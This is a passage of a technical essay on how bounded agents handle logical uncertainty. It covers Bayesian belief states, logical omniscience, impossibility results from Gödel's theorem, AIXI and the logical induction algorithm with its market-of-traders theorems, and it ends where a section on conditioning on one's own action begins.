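# How bounded agents assign probabilities, plan and remember under logical uncertainty

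## Why a bounded agent must act on unfinished reasoning

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the choice. An agent is anything that takes in observations and picks actions, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. In the standard version, Bayesian decision theory, the agent gives each possible outcome a probability, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the best average result. This version sets no limit on how much the agent can calculate or remember. Real agents are bounded in both respects, so they have to choose before they have worked out everything their beliefs imply, and they can remember only part of what has happened to them.

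### Agent, environment and belief state

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls the usual formal model "dualistic" because it treats the agent and its environment as separate things that take turns. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$, which often includes a numerical reward $r_t$. The history after $t$ steps is $h_t = a_1 o_1 \ldots a_t o_t$. A policy maps each state of the agent's memory to an action, or to a probability for each action. If the agent remembers everything, its memory holds $h_t$, so its policy can respond to any difference between two histories.

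To compare actions the agent needs a utility function $U$, a number for how good each outcome $x$ is. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_x P(x \mid a)\, U(x)$$

Environments usually have features that the agent cannot see. Take a pump whose valve is either stuck or free. The operator starts with a probability of 0.2 that it is stuck. At each inspection a warning light shows red with probability 0.9 if the valve is stuck and 0.3 if it is free, independently of earlier inspections. The light shows red. Bayes' rule gives

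$$P(\text{stuck} \mid \text{red}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.42} \approx 0.43$$

and a second red light raises the figure to about 0.69. Now suppose that a repair costs 5 in any case, while running the pump costs 10 if the valve is stuck and nothing if it is free. The expected cost of running is 2 before any inspection, 4.3 after one red light and 6.9 after two. Taking each decision on its own, the operator should keep the pump running after the first red light and call for the repair after the second.

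The pair of numbers (0.43 for stuck, 0.57 for free) is the operator's belief state: the probability distribution over the hidden states of the environment, given the history. If the hidden state can change between observations, and actions can affect it, the update has one more step. Writing $b_t(s)$ for the probability of state $s$ after $h_t$, and $a$ and $o$ for the next action and observation,

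$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s', a)\, \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b_t(s)}{P(o \mid h_t, a)}$$

The sum updates the old beliefs to account for the action's effects on the world. The factor in front of it gives more weight to the states that made the observation likely, and the denominator rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

### Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about what follows

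The operator did not know the condition of the valve but was given everything else in the calculation, including the probability of a red light if the valve is stuck. Sometimes a probability like that has to be worked out. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a black box with one chute going in and two coming out. Inside, a Rube Goldberg machine carries a ball through a long chain of levers and ramps and drops it into one of the two exits. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box may be unsure where the ball will come out, which is ordinary uncertainty about the world. But someone who has the complete blueprint may be just as unsure, because tracing the ball's path takes longer than they have. This is logical uncertainty, which is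 uncertainty about what follows from things they already believe.

Logical uncertainty also affects ordinary learning. Bayes' rule raises or lowers the probability of a hypothesis according to how well it predicted the observation. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent that cannot work out what a hypothesis predicts does not know how much to change that probability. If the warning light ran off a circuit too complicated to analyse, the operator could not work out the 0.9 and 0.3 that go into the formula.

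Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, illustrate the problem with a single bet. Option A pays the value of the $10^{100}$-th binary digit of $\pi$, which is either 1 or 0. Option B pays 0.6 for certain. The definition of $\pi$ determines the digit, so the agent doesn't need to observe anything more about the world. Bayesian decision theory can only recommend computing the digit, then taking A if it is 1 and B if it is 0. That is almost certainly impossible in practice. A method that needed even one step per digit would need $10^{100}$ steps, while the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

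A bounded agent that sees no pattern in the digits can reasonably give 1 and 0 equal probability. This gives A an expected payoff of 0.5, so the agent takes B. If B's sure payment had been 0.4, it would have taken A.

This reasoning assumes that the digits are pseudorandom, meaning that a rule determines them but nobody can predict them better than chance within a given computing budget. Nobody has proved this. Oesterheld and colleagues note that, as far as they know, it is an open question whether anyone can guess the $n$-th digit better than chance in fewer than about $n$ steps. The probability of one half therefore depends on the agent's computing budget as well as on the digit, and an agent with a shortcut would have reason to bet differently.

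The best argument for assigning probability one half to a digit that is already settled comes from repetition. Suppose the agent is offered the same terms on a long run of remote digits. Taking A every time earns about 0.5 a round and taking B earns 0.6. If the digits really are pseudorandom for this agent, no strategy it could carry out for choosing between A and B would beat 0.6 a round in the long run. The argument is weaker for a single bet, and Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the choice of B a strong normative intuition. They require a rational agent to learn, over many bets, to treat such digits as even chances, but not to do so from the start. They think no theory could do much more than this, such as state the best use of ten hours on a given computer for every possible problem, or the correct odds on Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the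 sum of two primes).

### Logical omniscience

Bayesian decision theory is unhelpful about the digit because it assumes logical omniscience, which means that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. This assumption comes with the ordinary rules of probability. I. J. Good's *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) states that if $H$ implies $E$ and $H$ has nonzero probability, then $P(E \mid H) = 1$. Let $H$ be the definition of $\pi$ and $E$ the sentence "the $10^{100}$-th binary digit is 1". $H$ implies either $E$ or its negation, so an agent that accepts $H$ must give $E$ probability 1 or 0. Assigning $E$ a probability of one half breaks this rule whichever value the digit has.

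Good, a statistician, later relaxed the rule. In his work on computer chess, he allowed probabilities to change through calculation alone, without new evidence. This is hard to avoid in chess. The rules and the position already determine whether White can force a win, but players still have to think because they can know both without knowing the answer.

Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the best-known foundation for probability as a personal degree of belief, raised the trouble against his own theory in 1967, with the same example of a remote digit of $\pi$. Someone who had to risk money on the digit could comply fully with the theory only by computing it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage's complaint is about cost. The theory has no place to enter the price of thinking, because it treats the thinking as already done. (Whether a nearer and cheaper digit would be worth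 computing is a matter for the section on planning by search.)

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking (2012) revises the rules of probability to deal with Savage's example. He requires a person to be certain of a logical truth only once they know that it is one. They may therefore assign a probability of one half before doing the computation, but must assign 1 or 0 afterwards. This fits how people treat mathematics, but it makes the rules much weaker. If $\varphi$ implies $\psi$ and the agent has not noticed, the revised rules allow it to consider $\varphi$ more probable than $\psi$.

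The standard defence of the stricter rules is the Dutch book argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines a Dutch book as a combination of wagers that deductive logic alone shows to entail a sure loss. According to the argument, agents whose probabilities break the rules will accept one. An agent that assigns probability one half to the digit being 1 will pay 0.5 for a ticket worth 1 if the digit is 1. If the digit is 0, deductive logic shows that the ticket loses, so a single purchase is enough to count as a Dutch book. If the digit is 1, the agent can lose by selling the same ticket for 0.5.

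But a bookmaker must compute the digit to be sure of taking the agent's money, and a bookmaker with the same computer as the agent does not know which side of the bet to offer. Demski and Garrabrant therefore ask for protection only against bets that a limited amount of calculation can find. Logical inductors, the subject of the next section, meet a requirement of this kind. Some philosophers keep logical omniscience as a standard for ideally rational agents, which is coherent but gives the person choosing between A and B no advice they can follow.

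### No algorithm can respect all of arithmetic

The digit of $\pi$ is computable, so enough time would settle it. But no computable assignment of probabilities can respect all the consequences of a theory as rich as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, however long the computation runs.

The reason is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the strong form that Demski and Garrabrant use. Arithmetic leaves some sentences undecided, and no algorithm can extend it to a consistent theory that decides all of them. Extending this result to probabilities requires a definition of a coherent probability assignment. The standard definition, which Soares and Fallenstein trace to the logician Haim Gaifman in 1964, is a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories. A sentence's probability is the total weight on the theories that contain it. A distribution respects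 arithmetic if it puts all its weight on theories that contain the axioms of arithmetic.

Suppose a program could calculate such probabilities to any number of decimal places. List all the sentences of arithmetic, $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$, and go through them in order, accepting either each sentence or its negation. Let $\psi$ be the conjunction of everything accepted so far, and suppose it has positive probability. Since

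$$P(\psi \wedge \varphi_n) + P(\psi \wedge \neg\varphi_n) = P(\psi) > 0$$

at least one of the two terms on the left is above zero. Calculate both to more and more decimal places until one of them shows itself to be positive, accept that option, and go on to the next sentence. The procedure never gets stuck and never contradicts itself or the axioms, because a contradiction would have probability zero. It would therefore be an algorithm that extends arithmetic to a complete and consistent theory, and Gödel's theorem says there is none. So the program cannot exist.

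One has to give up either computability or consistency. Demski and Garrabrant report that a bounded agent does badly if it gives up consistency by starting with some computable probabilities and conditioning on each theorem as it proves it. Such a starting point contains no correct hypothesis, and as the agent proves more theorems, its beliefs keep fluctuating without settling on reasonable estimates. Approximating an uncomputable ideal in stages does not always work either. Soares and Fallenstein cite a prior over logical sentences with desirable properties, which Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed in 2013, and a proof from the same year by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computation can even approximate it.

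### Computing time and memory

The best-known picture of an agent with neither shortage begins with Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 studied how to predict a stream of bits from an unknown computable source. His universal prior is the distribution that results from feeding coin flips, as a program, to a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. A program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so short programs count for more. Hutter added actions and rewards in 2000, and called the resulting agent AIXI. At step $k$, with $m$ the last step that matters, it chooses

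$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $U$ is now the universal machine. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would answer the agent's actions with exactly those observations and rewards. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might send next and pick AIXI's best reply, step by step, out to $m$. The entire history appears in the condition on $q$, so AIXI forgets nothing, and it knows what every program outputs, so it has no logical uncertainty. In prediction it falls behind any computable rival by no more than a fixed total amount, which depends on the rival's weight in the prior. No computer can run it.

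An agent that is part of its environment cannot come close to this, because it is smaller than the environment and has no room for an exact model of it. Such an agent runs short of two things, and each shortage causes different problems.

Computing time limits what the agent has worked out. In the bet on $\pi$, the agent has all the premises it needs but hasn't yet derived the conclusion. The same limit applies to planning, even when no difficult mathematics is involved. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, an agent that looks twenty steps ahead as AIXI does must go through $10^{40}$ sequences.

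An agent can carry forward only what fits in its memory. An operator who reacts only to the current warning light must do the same thing at two successive inspections that both show red, even when the right decisions differ. Remembering one bit, whether the previous inspection also showed red, is enough to fix this. Larger problems can require far more memory. In a plant with a hundred valves whose faults may be connected, the full belief state is a list of $2^{100}$ probabilities, or about $10^{30}$, so most agents will have to use a cruder summary.

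To some extent, an agent can substitute memory for computing time, or computing time for memory. Storing the result of a calculation saves doing it again, and an agent that forgets the result can recover it by repeating the calculation. Thinking alone can't recover a forgotten observation. The operator can work out what colour the light was yesterday only if some trace of it survives in a logbook or in the state of the pump.

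## How logical induction gives probabilities to unproved statements

A bounded agent can't be safe from every betting strategy, so *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) requires protection only from strategies that a computer can work out in a reasonable time. The paper gives an algorithm whose probabilities meet this requirement. It also proves that any probabilities that meet it will, in the long run, follow patterns in mathematics before proofs are available.

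### Sentences as shares

The model divides time into days. Each day, new theorems arrive from a deductive process, which is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq \ldots$. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters. The process is like a public database to which mathematicians keep submitting machine-checked proofs.

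On day $n$ the agent gives each sentence $\varphi$ a probability $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$, which is also the price at which it must buy or sell shares of $\varphi$. A share pays \$1 if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm gives only finitely many sentences a price above zero on any day, so the agent could write down its beliefs as a finite list. The list separates what the agent already believes from what it could work out with more time.

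A trader is a program that places an order each day. An order to buy 3 shares of $\varphi$ and sell 2 of $\psi$, at prices of 0.40 and 0.30, costs $3 \times 0.40 - 2 \times 0.30 = 0.60$ dollars. The number of shares can depend on the prices, including that day's, so the trader submits a formula that calculates quantities from prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to write its order for day $n$ grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^{10}$.

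The quantities must also vary continuously with the prices. Gödel's methods make it possible to write an arithmetic sentence $\chi$ that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought $\chi$ below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would make money at every price. Continuity rules this trader out, because a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

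### When a trader exploits the prices

Some bets stay open for a long time, and some never settle, because arithmetic neither proves nor refutes the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every world that is still plausible. A plausible world on day $n$ is an assignment of true or false to all sentences that makes everything in $D_n$ true and respects "and", "or" and "not". It may contradict arithmetic in some way that the deductive process has not yet exposed. If $\mathbb{W}$ is such a world and $T_i$ is the trader's transaction on day $i$, including the cash it paid or received, then the trader's net worth in $\mathbb{W}$ is $\mathbb{W}\left(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\right)$. The trader exploits the prices if the set

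$$\left\{ \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \right\}$$

is bounded below but not bounded above. In other words, there is a fixed limit on what the trader can lose, and no limit on what it might gain.

Suppose the agent prices "$1+1=2$" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof arrives on day $t$, some plausible world still makes the sentence false, so the trader could lose what it has spent, which is at most about $t/2$ dollars. From day $t$ onwards, every share it buys for 50 cents is worth a dollar. The trader therefore exploits the prices, because its gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.

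A trader can also exploit the prices of sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but neither sentence alone, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost \$5. Once the deductive process has produced "$\varphi$ or $\psi$", the holding is worth at least \$10 in every plausible world, although neither sentence ever pays out.

A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using logical inductors for programs in game theory that read an opponent's source code and cooperate only if they find a proof that the opponent will cooperate too. A logical inductor would give such a program a probability that the opponent will cooperate, which it otherwise lacks until it finds a proof.

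### The algorithm

The algorithm must defend against infinitely many traders, so it combines them into a single trader and, each day, finds prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing.

The logical induction algorithm first needs a list of the efficiently computable traders. No general method can determine whether a given program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for as many steps as the paired polynomial allows, and counts the trader's order as zero if the program hasn't finished by then. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list.

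Next, the algorithm gives the traders budgets. It scales down a trader's order whenever the full order could bring the trader's losses above its budget of $b$ dollars in some plausible world. If the trader's losses would have stayed within $b$ anyway, its orders don't change. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader will need, so the algorithm runs a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget.

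It then adds the copies together. Writing $B_n^{k,b}$ for the order of trader $k$ with budget $b$, the combined order on day $n$ is

$$F_n = \sum_{k \le n} \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, B_n^{k,b}$$

so that each trader joins on the day that matches its place on the list. The weights shrink fast enough that the combined trader can never lose more than $\sum_{k,b} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2$ dollars. If any copy can gain without limit, the combined trader gets a fixed fraction of that gain, less at most \$2, which is still unlimited. So if any efficiently computable trader exploits the prices, the combined trader does too.

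The last step is to find the prices. Let $V$ be a trial set of prices for the sentences in today's order, and let $F_n(V)[\varphi]$ be the number of shares of $\varphi$ that the combined trader would buy at those prices, with sales counted as negative. Adjust each price by the rule

$$V(\varphi) \;\mapsto\; \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\varphi) + F_n(V)[\varphi])\big)$$

which raises the price of whatever the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell. The rule is continuous because the orders are. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, if the trader still wants to buy a sentence, its price must already be 1, and if it still wants to sell one, its price must be 0. Nobody can profit by paying a full dollar for a share or by selling one for nothing.

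The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so on day $n$ the algorithm searches lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the combined trader's trades that day gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. Over all days these gains add up to at most \$1, so neither the combined trader nor any trader in it exploits the prices.

### How a trader moves a price

This example simplifies one in the paper. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the only way to prove this in arithmetic is one input at a time, by running the program. Let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$". Trading in $\varphi_n$ starts on day $n$, and its proof arrives a day later. Only two traders take part, with equal weight. The first has noticed the pattern, has more money than it needs, and orders $0.9 - p$ shares when the price is $p$. The second is a sceptic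 with a budget of \$2, and orders $3(0.3 - p)$ shares.

The total order is $1.8 - 4p$, which is zero at a price of 0.45. At that price, the first trader buys 0.45 shares and the sceptic sells 0.45. The sentence turns out to be true, so the sceptic loses $0.45 \times 0.55 = 0.2475$ dollars. After eight days it has lost \$1.98.

On the ninth day the sceptic can risk only its last two cents. Selling $s$ shares at price $p$ risks $s(1-p)$, so the market balances when $s = 0.9 - p$ and $s(1-p) = 0.02$, which gives $p = 0.8$ and $s = 0.1$. The sceptic then loses the two cents, and from the tenth day the price is 0.9. In the full algorithm the price would rise further, because the list includes traders that will pay 0.95 or 0.99 for a sentence of this kind.

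If proofs take longer to arrive, the first trader has to limit how many bets it holds at once, because every open bet counts as a loss in some plausible world and too many would use up its budget. It can still profit by buying a few shares, waiting for the proofs, and then buying again.

### What the prices learn

Garrabrant and colleagues prove their theorems by contradiction. If the prices lacked some desirable property, an efficiently computable trader could exploit them, but no such trader can exploit prices that meet the logical induction criterion.

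The first theorem is that the price of each sentence converges to a limit, $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$. If a price kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, a trader could buy low and sell high forever without ever holding more than one share. The limits form a coherent probability distribution over the complete, consistent extensions of the axioms. Theorems get probability 1, refutable sentences get 0, and sentences that the axioms leave undecided get probabilities strictly in between. This is consistent with the impossibility result in the previous section because only the prices on each finite day are computable, not the limits.

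The limit is of little use to an agent that has to act now. The next theorem is more helpful. Let $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$ be theorems that a program can write down efficiently, however hard they are to prove. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) \to 1$$

Suppose $\varphi_n$ is not proved until day $2^n$. For large enough $n$, the price of $\varphi_n$ is still close to 1 by day $n$. If the price fell below $1 - \varepsilon$ infinitely often, a trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait for the proof and repeat, making at least $\varepsilon$ each time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

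Some sequences have no such pattern. Let $\varphi_n$ now be the sentence "the $A(n)$-th decimal digit of $\pi$ is a 7", where $A$ is a function that grows extremely fast, so that the digits stay far out of computing range. A program can write these sentences quickly, but each is either true or false and apparently nobody can cheaply tell which. To make this precise, take any rule that gives each sentence a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, where the weights have an infinite sum and the rule is efficiently computable, with continuous use of past and present prices allowed. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if

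$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i\, t_i}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i} = p$$

for every such rule, where $t_i$ is 1 if $\varphi_i$ is a theorem and 0 if it is refutable. No rule of this kind can pick out a group of sentences that are true more often, or less often, than the rest. For such sequences the theorem states that $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) \to p$.

If the remote digits of $\pi$ are pseudorandom in this sense, the price of "it is a 7" approaches 0.1, as do the prices of the other nine values. Each price stays near 0.1 until the deductive process settles the digit, then moves to 0 or 1. In the same way, an agent can come to assign a probability of about 1/2 to each value of a remote binary digit. As with the bets on $\pi$ in the previous section, the guarantee covers a long run of digits and does not determine the price for any single digit.

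Prices also come to reflect logical relations between sentences that have not yet been proved or disproved. If a program can efficiently generate three sentences for each day, exactly one of which is true, the sum of their prices approaches 1. An agent can therefore assign sensible probabilities to a program's possible outputs while the program is still running.

Calibration is harder to guarantee. Suppose one remote digit of $\pi$ determines whether a single sentence is true, the next digit determines ten sentences together, the next a hundred, and so on. Assigning each sentence a probability of 0.5 is reasonable, but a trillion sentences in a row may then turn out false, making the agent look badly calibrated at that point. The general theorem guarantees that the average error of the probabilities goes to zero if the frequency of truth converges, but only that it repeatedly returns close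 to zero if the frequency keeps fluctuating.

An agent waiting for a computation would also like to know whether it will ever stop, but no algorithm can decide this for all programs. If none of the programs in a sequence ever halts, the probability a logical inductor assigns to "program $n$ halts within $f(n)$ steps" goes to 0 for any computable function $f$, even when the axioms can't prove that the programs run forever. The agent may never become certain that they will never halt, but it learns not to expect an answer within any time it can specify.

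Logical inductors can handle ordinary uncertainty about the world as well. Add to the language a series of symbols for observed bits, about which the axioms are silent. The limiting prices then give every finite string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the weight that Solomonoff's universal prior gives it. Conditional probabilities work too. Dividing $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi \wedge \psi)$ by $\mathbb{P}_n(\psi)$ gives a logical inductor for the theory with $\psi$ added as an axiom, provided one caps the ratio at 1. The cap is necessary because early prices can be badly inconsistent. On day 17 the agent might price "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" at 0.12 and $\psi$ alone at 0.01, which would make the ratio 12. (Whether an agent should choose by conditioning on its own actions is the question of the next section.)

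### Beliefs about its own prices

The algorithm is a computation, so sentences of arithmetic can describe its prices, and the algorithm assigns prices to those sentences too. For example, the sentence "$a < \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) < b$" means that the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ is between $a$ and $b$. If the price is inside these bounds by a margin, which can shrink towards zero as $n$ grows, then the price of this sentence on day $n$ approaches 1. If it is outside them by such a margin, the price of the sentence approaches 0. An agent of this kind therefore becomes accurate about its current beliefs, except when a price is too close to one of the bounds.

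The exception keeps self-referential sentences from causing a contradiction. Let $\chi_n$ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day $n$ is below 0.8. If the price were clearly below 0.8, the sentence would be true and the share underpriced. If the price were clearly above 0.8, the sentence would be false and the share worthless. The theorem is that $\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) \to 0.8$. The price ends up so close to 0.8 that efficient traders can't determine which side it is on, and have no basis for treating "below" as more or less than 80% likely.

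The agent also has beliefs about its future prices. Let $f(n)$ be a day later than $n$, with $f$ reasonably easy to compute. Write $\mathbb{E}_n$ for the agent's expected value on day $n$ of a quantity $X$ between 0 and 1, which it calculates from prices as $\mathbb{E}_n(X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \mathbb{P}_n(X > i/n)$. One theorem is that

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) - \mathbb{E}_n\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big) \to 0$$

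The current price approaches the price the agent expects to set later. If the current price were predictably lower than the later one, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later.

The self-trust theorem is stronger, because it covers what the agent should believe now on the supposition that it will later be confident. Let $\mathbb{1}(\varphi)$ be 1 if $\varphi$ is true and 0 otherwise. Let $\mathrm{Ind}_\delta(x > p)$ be 0 when $x \le p$, rise in a straight line as $x$ goes from $p$ to $p + \delta$, and be 1 after that. Then, for any small positive margins $\delta_n$ and any thresholds $p_n$ that one can compute efficiently,

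$$\mathbb{E}_n\Big(\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n) \cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p_n\big)\Big) \;\gtrsim_n\; p_n \cdot \mathbb{E}_n\Big(\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p_n\big)\Big)$$

where $\gtrsim_n$ means that any shortfall on the left-hand side vanishes as $n$ grows. Dividing both sides by the expectation on the right gives the rough reading

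$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

Suppose the agent now gives a conjecture probability 0.3. Conditional on the agent later giving it more than 0.95, its current probability for the conjecture should be at least about 0.95. The agent treats its later confidence as a sign that it will have found good reasons. This approximation holds only if the probability of the condition stays bounded away from zero. If that probability tends to zero, both sides of the theorem's inequality do too, and the inequality no longer constrains the conditional probability.

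The theorem uses a gradual threshold because with a sharp one it would be false for some self-referential sentences. One such sentence is true exactly when its later price is below 0.5. If the agent supposes that the later price will be 0.5 or more, then under that supposition the sentence is false, and the agent should give it probability 0 rather than at least 0.5. The theorem covers only beliefs. The section on keeping to a plan discusses whether an agent should rely on its later self to carry out a plan.

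### No deadline and a very long computation

All these guarantees concern the long run, so the criterion doesn't constrain an agent's beliefs on any particular day. A logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23 were set to zero, because changing finitely many days never affects whether a trader can exploit the rest of the sequence.

No general formula can give the time by which a theorem's price must be close to 1. Suppose a computable function gave, for every sentence $\varphi$ and margin $\varepsilon$, a day after which the price of $\varphi$ stays above $1 - \varepsilon$ if $\varphi$ is a theorem. One could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches in parallel. One search looks for a proof, and the other looks for a margin $\varepsilon$ and a day after the corresponding deadline on which the price is $1 - \varepsilon$ or less, which would show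 that there is no proof. One of the searches must succeed, because sentences without a proof have limiting prices below 1. But no algorithm can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so the function can't exist. This argument rules out a single computable bound for all sentences, but useful bounds might still hold for narrower classes. Garrabrant and colleagues don't supply any.

The algorithm requires an enormous amount of computation. To check one list of prices, it has to go through every combination of true and false for the sentences involved. A hundred sentences can have $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$, and the algorithm may have to try a vast number of lists before one works. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as impractical. They give no overall running time because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices.

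The running time also affects how useful the theorem about hard-to-prove sentences is. The traders must finish in polynomial time, but the algorithm that sets the prices has no such limit. If it gets $\varphi_n$ right by day $n$ and the proof would have come on day $2^n$, it is ahead in days, but computing one day's prices may take longer than finding the proof directly. The algorithm saves computing time only when the proofs are so long that finding them takes longer than computing the prices. Restricting the traders further, say to $n^2$ steps, would allow a faster algorithm, but its prices would be safe against fewer strategies and would reflect fewer patterns.

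The algorithm also doesn't choose which sentences to work on or how long to spend on them. Someone deciding whether to bet on one digit wants to work on that digit, and only for as long as the bet justifies, but the algorithm prices whatever sentences its traders place orders on. Savage's complaint about the effort that thinking takes therefore still applies.

### Rival accounts and the 2026 impossibility results

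One of the main alternatives to logical induction, the prior of Hutter and colleagues, is not computable, but it learns universal statements from their instances. For example, its probability for "for every $x$, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" approaches 1 as it is conditioned on more and more cases. Another alternative, an algorithm that Demski published in 2012, is computable and, like logical induction, becomes coherent in the limit.

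An agent can get every theorem right in the limit and still be useless as a guide to unproved statements. It could give every sentence probability 0, search for proofs, and switch to 1 whenever it finds one. Garrabrant and colleagues think the main advantage of their method over Demski's is that its probabilities become reasonable earlier. In return, they give up certainty about universal statements. If arithmetic can't prove the general statement about the program, that statement's price stays below 1 in the limit, even though the price of each instance goes to 1. Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that some such sacrifice is unavoidable for any method that a computer can approximate, if the method is at least weakly coherent and gives undecided sentences probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

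In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) study how close a coherent assignment of probabilities can come to being computable. They start from two demands the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of any formal theory of inductive reasoning. Its language should be rich enough for science, which they take to include at least arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable.

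Their first result concerns the framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed in 1982, which gives probability 1 to every truth about the whole numbers. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. Such a formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

One might ask instead only that theorems of Peano arithmetic get probability 1. Mercier and colleagues show that this does not help if one keeps Gaifman's condition,

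$$P(\exists x\, \psi(x)) = \sup_n P\big(\psi(0) \vee \ldots \vee \psi(n)\big)$$

which makes the probability of a universal statement equal to the limit of the probabilities of its first $n$ instances taken together. In the example of the program, arithmetic proves every finite batch of instances, so the universal statement must have probability 1. The same reasoning carries over to more and more complex sentences, until every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has 0.

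Without Gaifman's condition, some assignments are computable in the limit, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses for each sentence that converges to its probability. Mercier and colleagues build one by going through the sentences in order, accepting each unless it contradicts the axioms and earlier choices, and averaging several complete theories made this way. They also prove that computability in the limit is the best possible. The previous section explained why no program can compute such probabilities. A program also can't approach them steadily from below or from above. Because $P(\varphi) + P(\neg\varphi) = 1$, a lower bound on the probability of $\neg\varphi$ gives an upper bound on that of $\varphi$, so steady approximation from one side would give both bounds and make the probabilities computable.

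Mercier and colleagues do not discuss logical induction, but their results can be applied to it. Their impossibility proof doesn't cover the daily prices, because on any given day the algorithm gives a price of zero to all but finitely many sentences, and so to infinitely many theorems. The limiting prices $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ do meet the proof's conditions, so they can't be computable. This agrees with Garrabrant and colleagues, who had already noted that the limit is computable only in the weaker sense and that no algorithm can approximate it from below.

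The 2026 paper's criticism of limits also applies to logical induction. Statisticians can rely on results about very large samples because they can usually estimate how fast the error shrinks. When a probability is computable only in the limit, no one can tell at any finite stage how far off the current guess is, and Mercier and colleagues conclude that for finite reasoners "a miss here is as good as a mile." Logical induction partly answers this, because its theorems about patterns apply to the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ as well as to the eventual limit, but those theorems don't give a rate of convergence either.

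Mercier and colleagues leave open how to define computable probabilities that learn logical facts over time, and suggest allowing "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that need not be consistent. The plausible worlds of logical induction are already of this kind. On day $n$ some of them can contradict arithmetic, and a trader's possible losses in such worlds count until the deductive process rules those worlds out.

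## Why conditioning on an action can give the wrong choice

An agent with probabilities for unfinished computations still needs a rule for turning them into choices. The obvious rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility, conditional on taking it. If $A$ is the agent's action and $U$ its utility, the figure for action $a$ is

$$E(U \mid A=a) = \sum_u u\,\frac{P(U=u \,\wedge\, A=a)}{P(A=a)}$$

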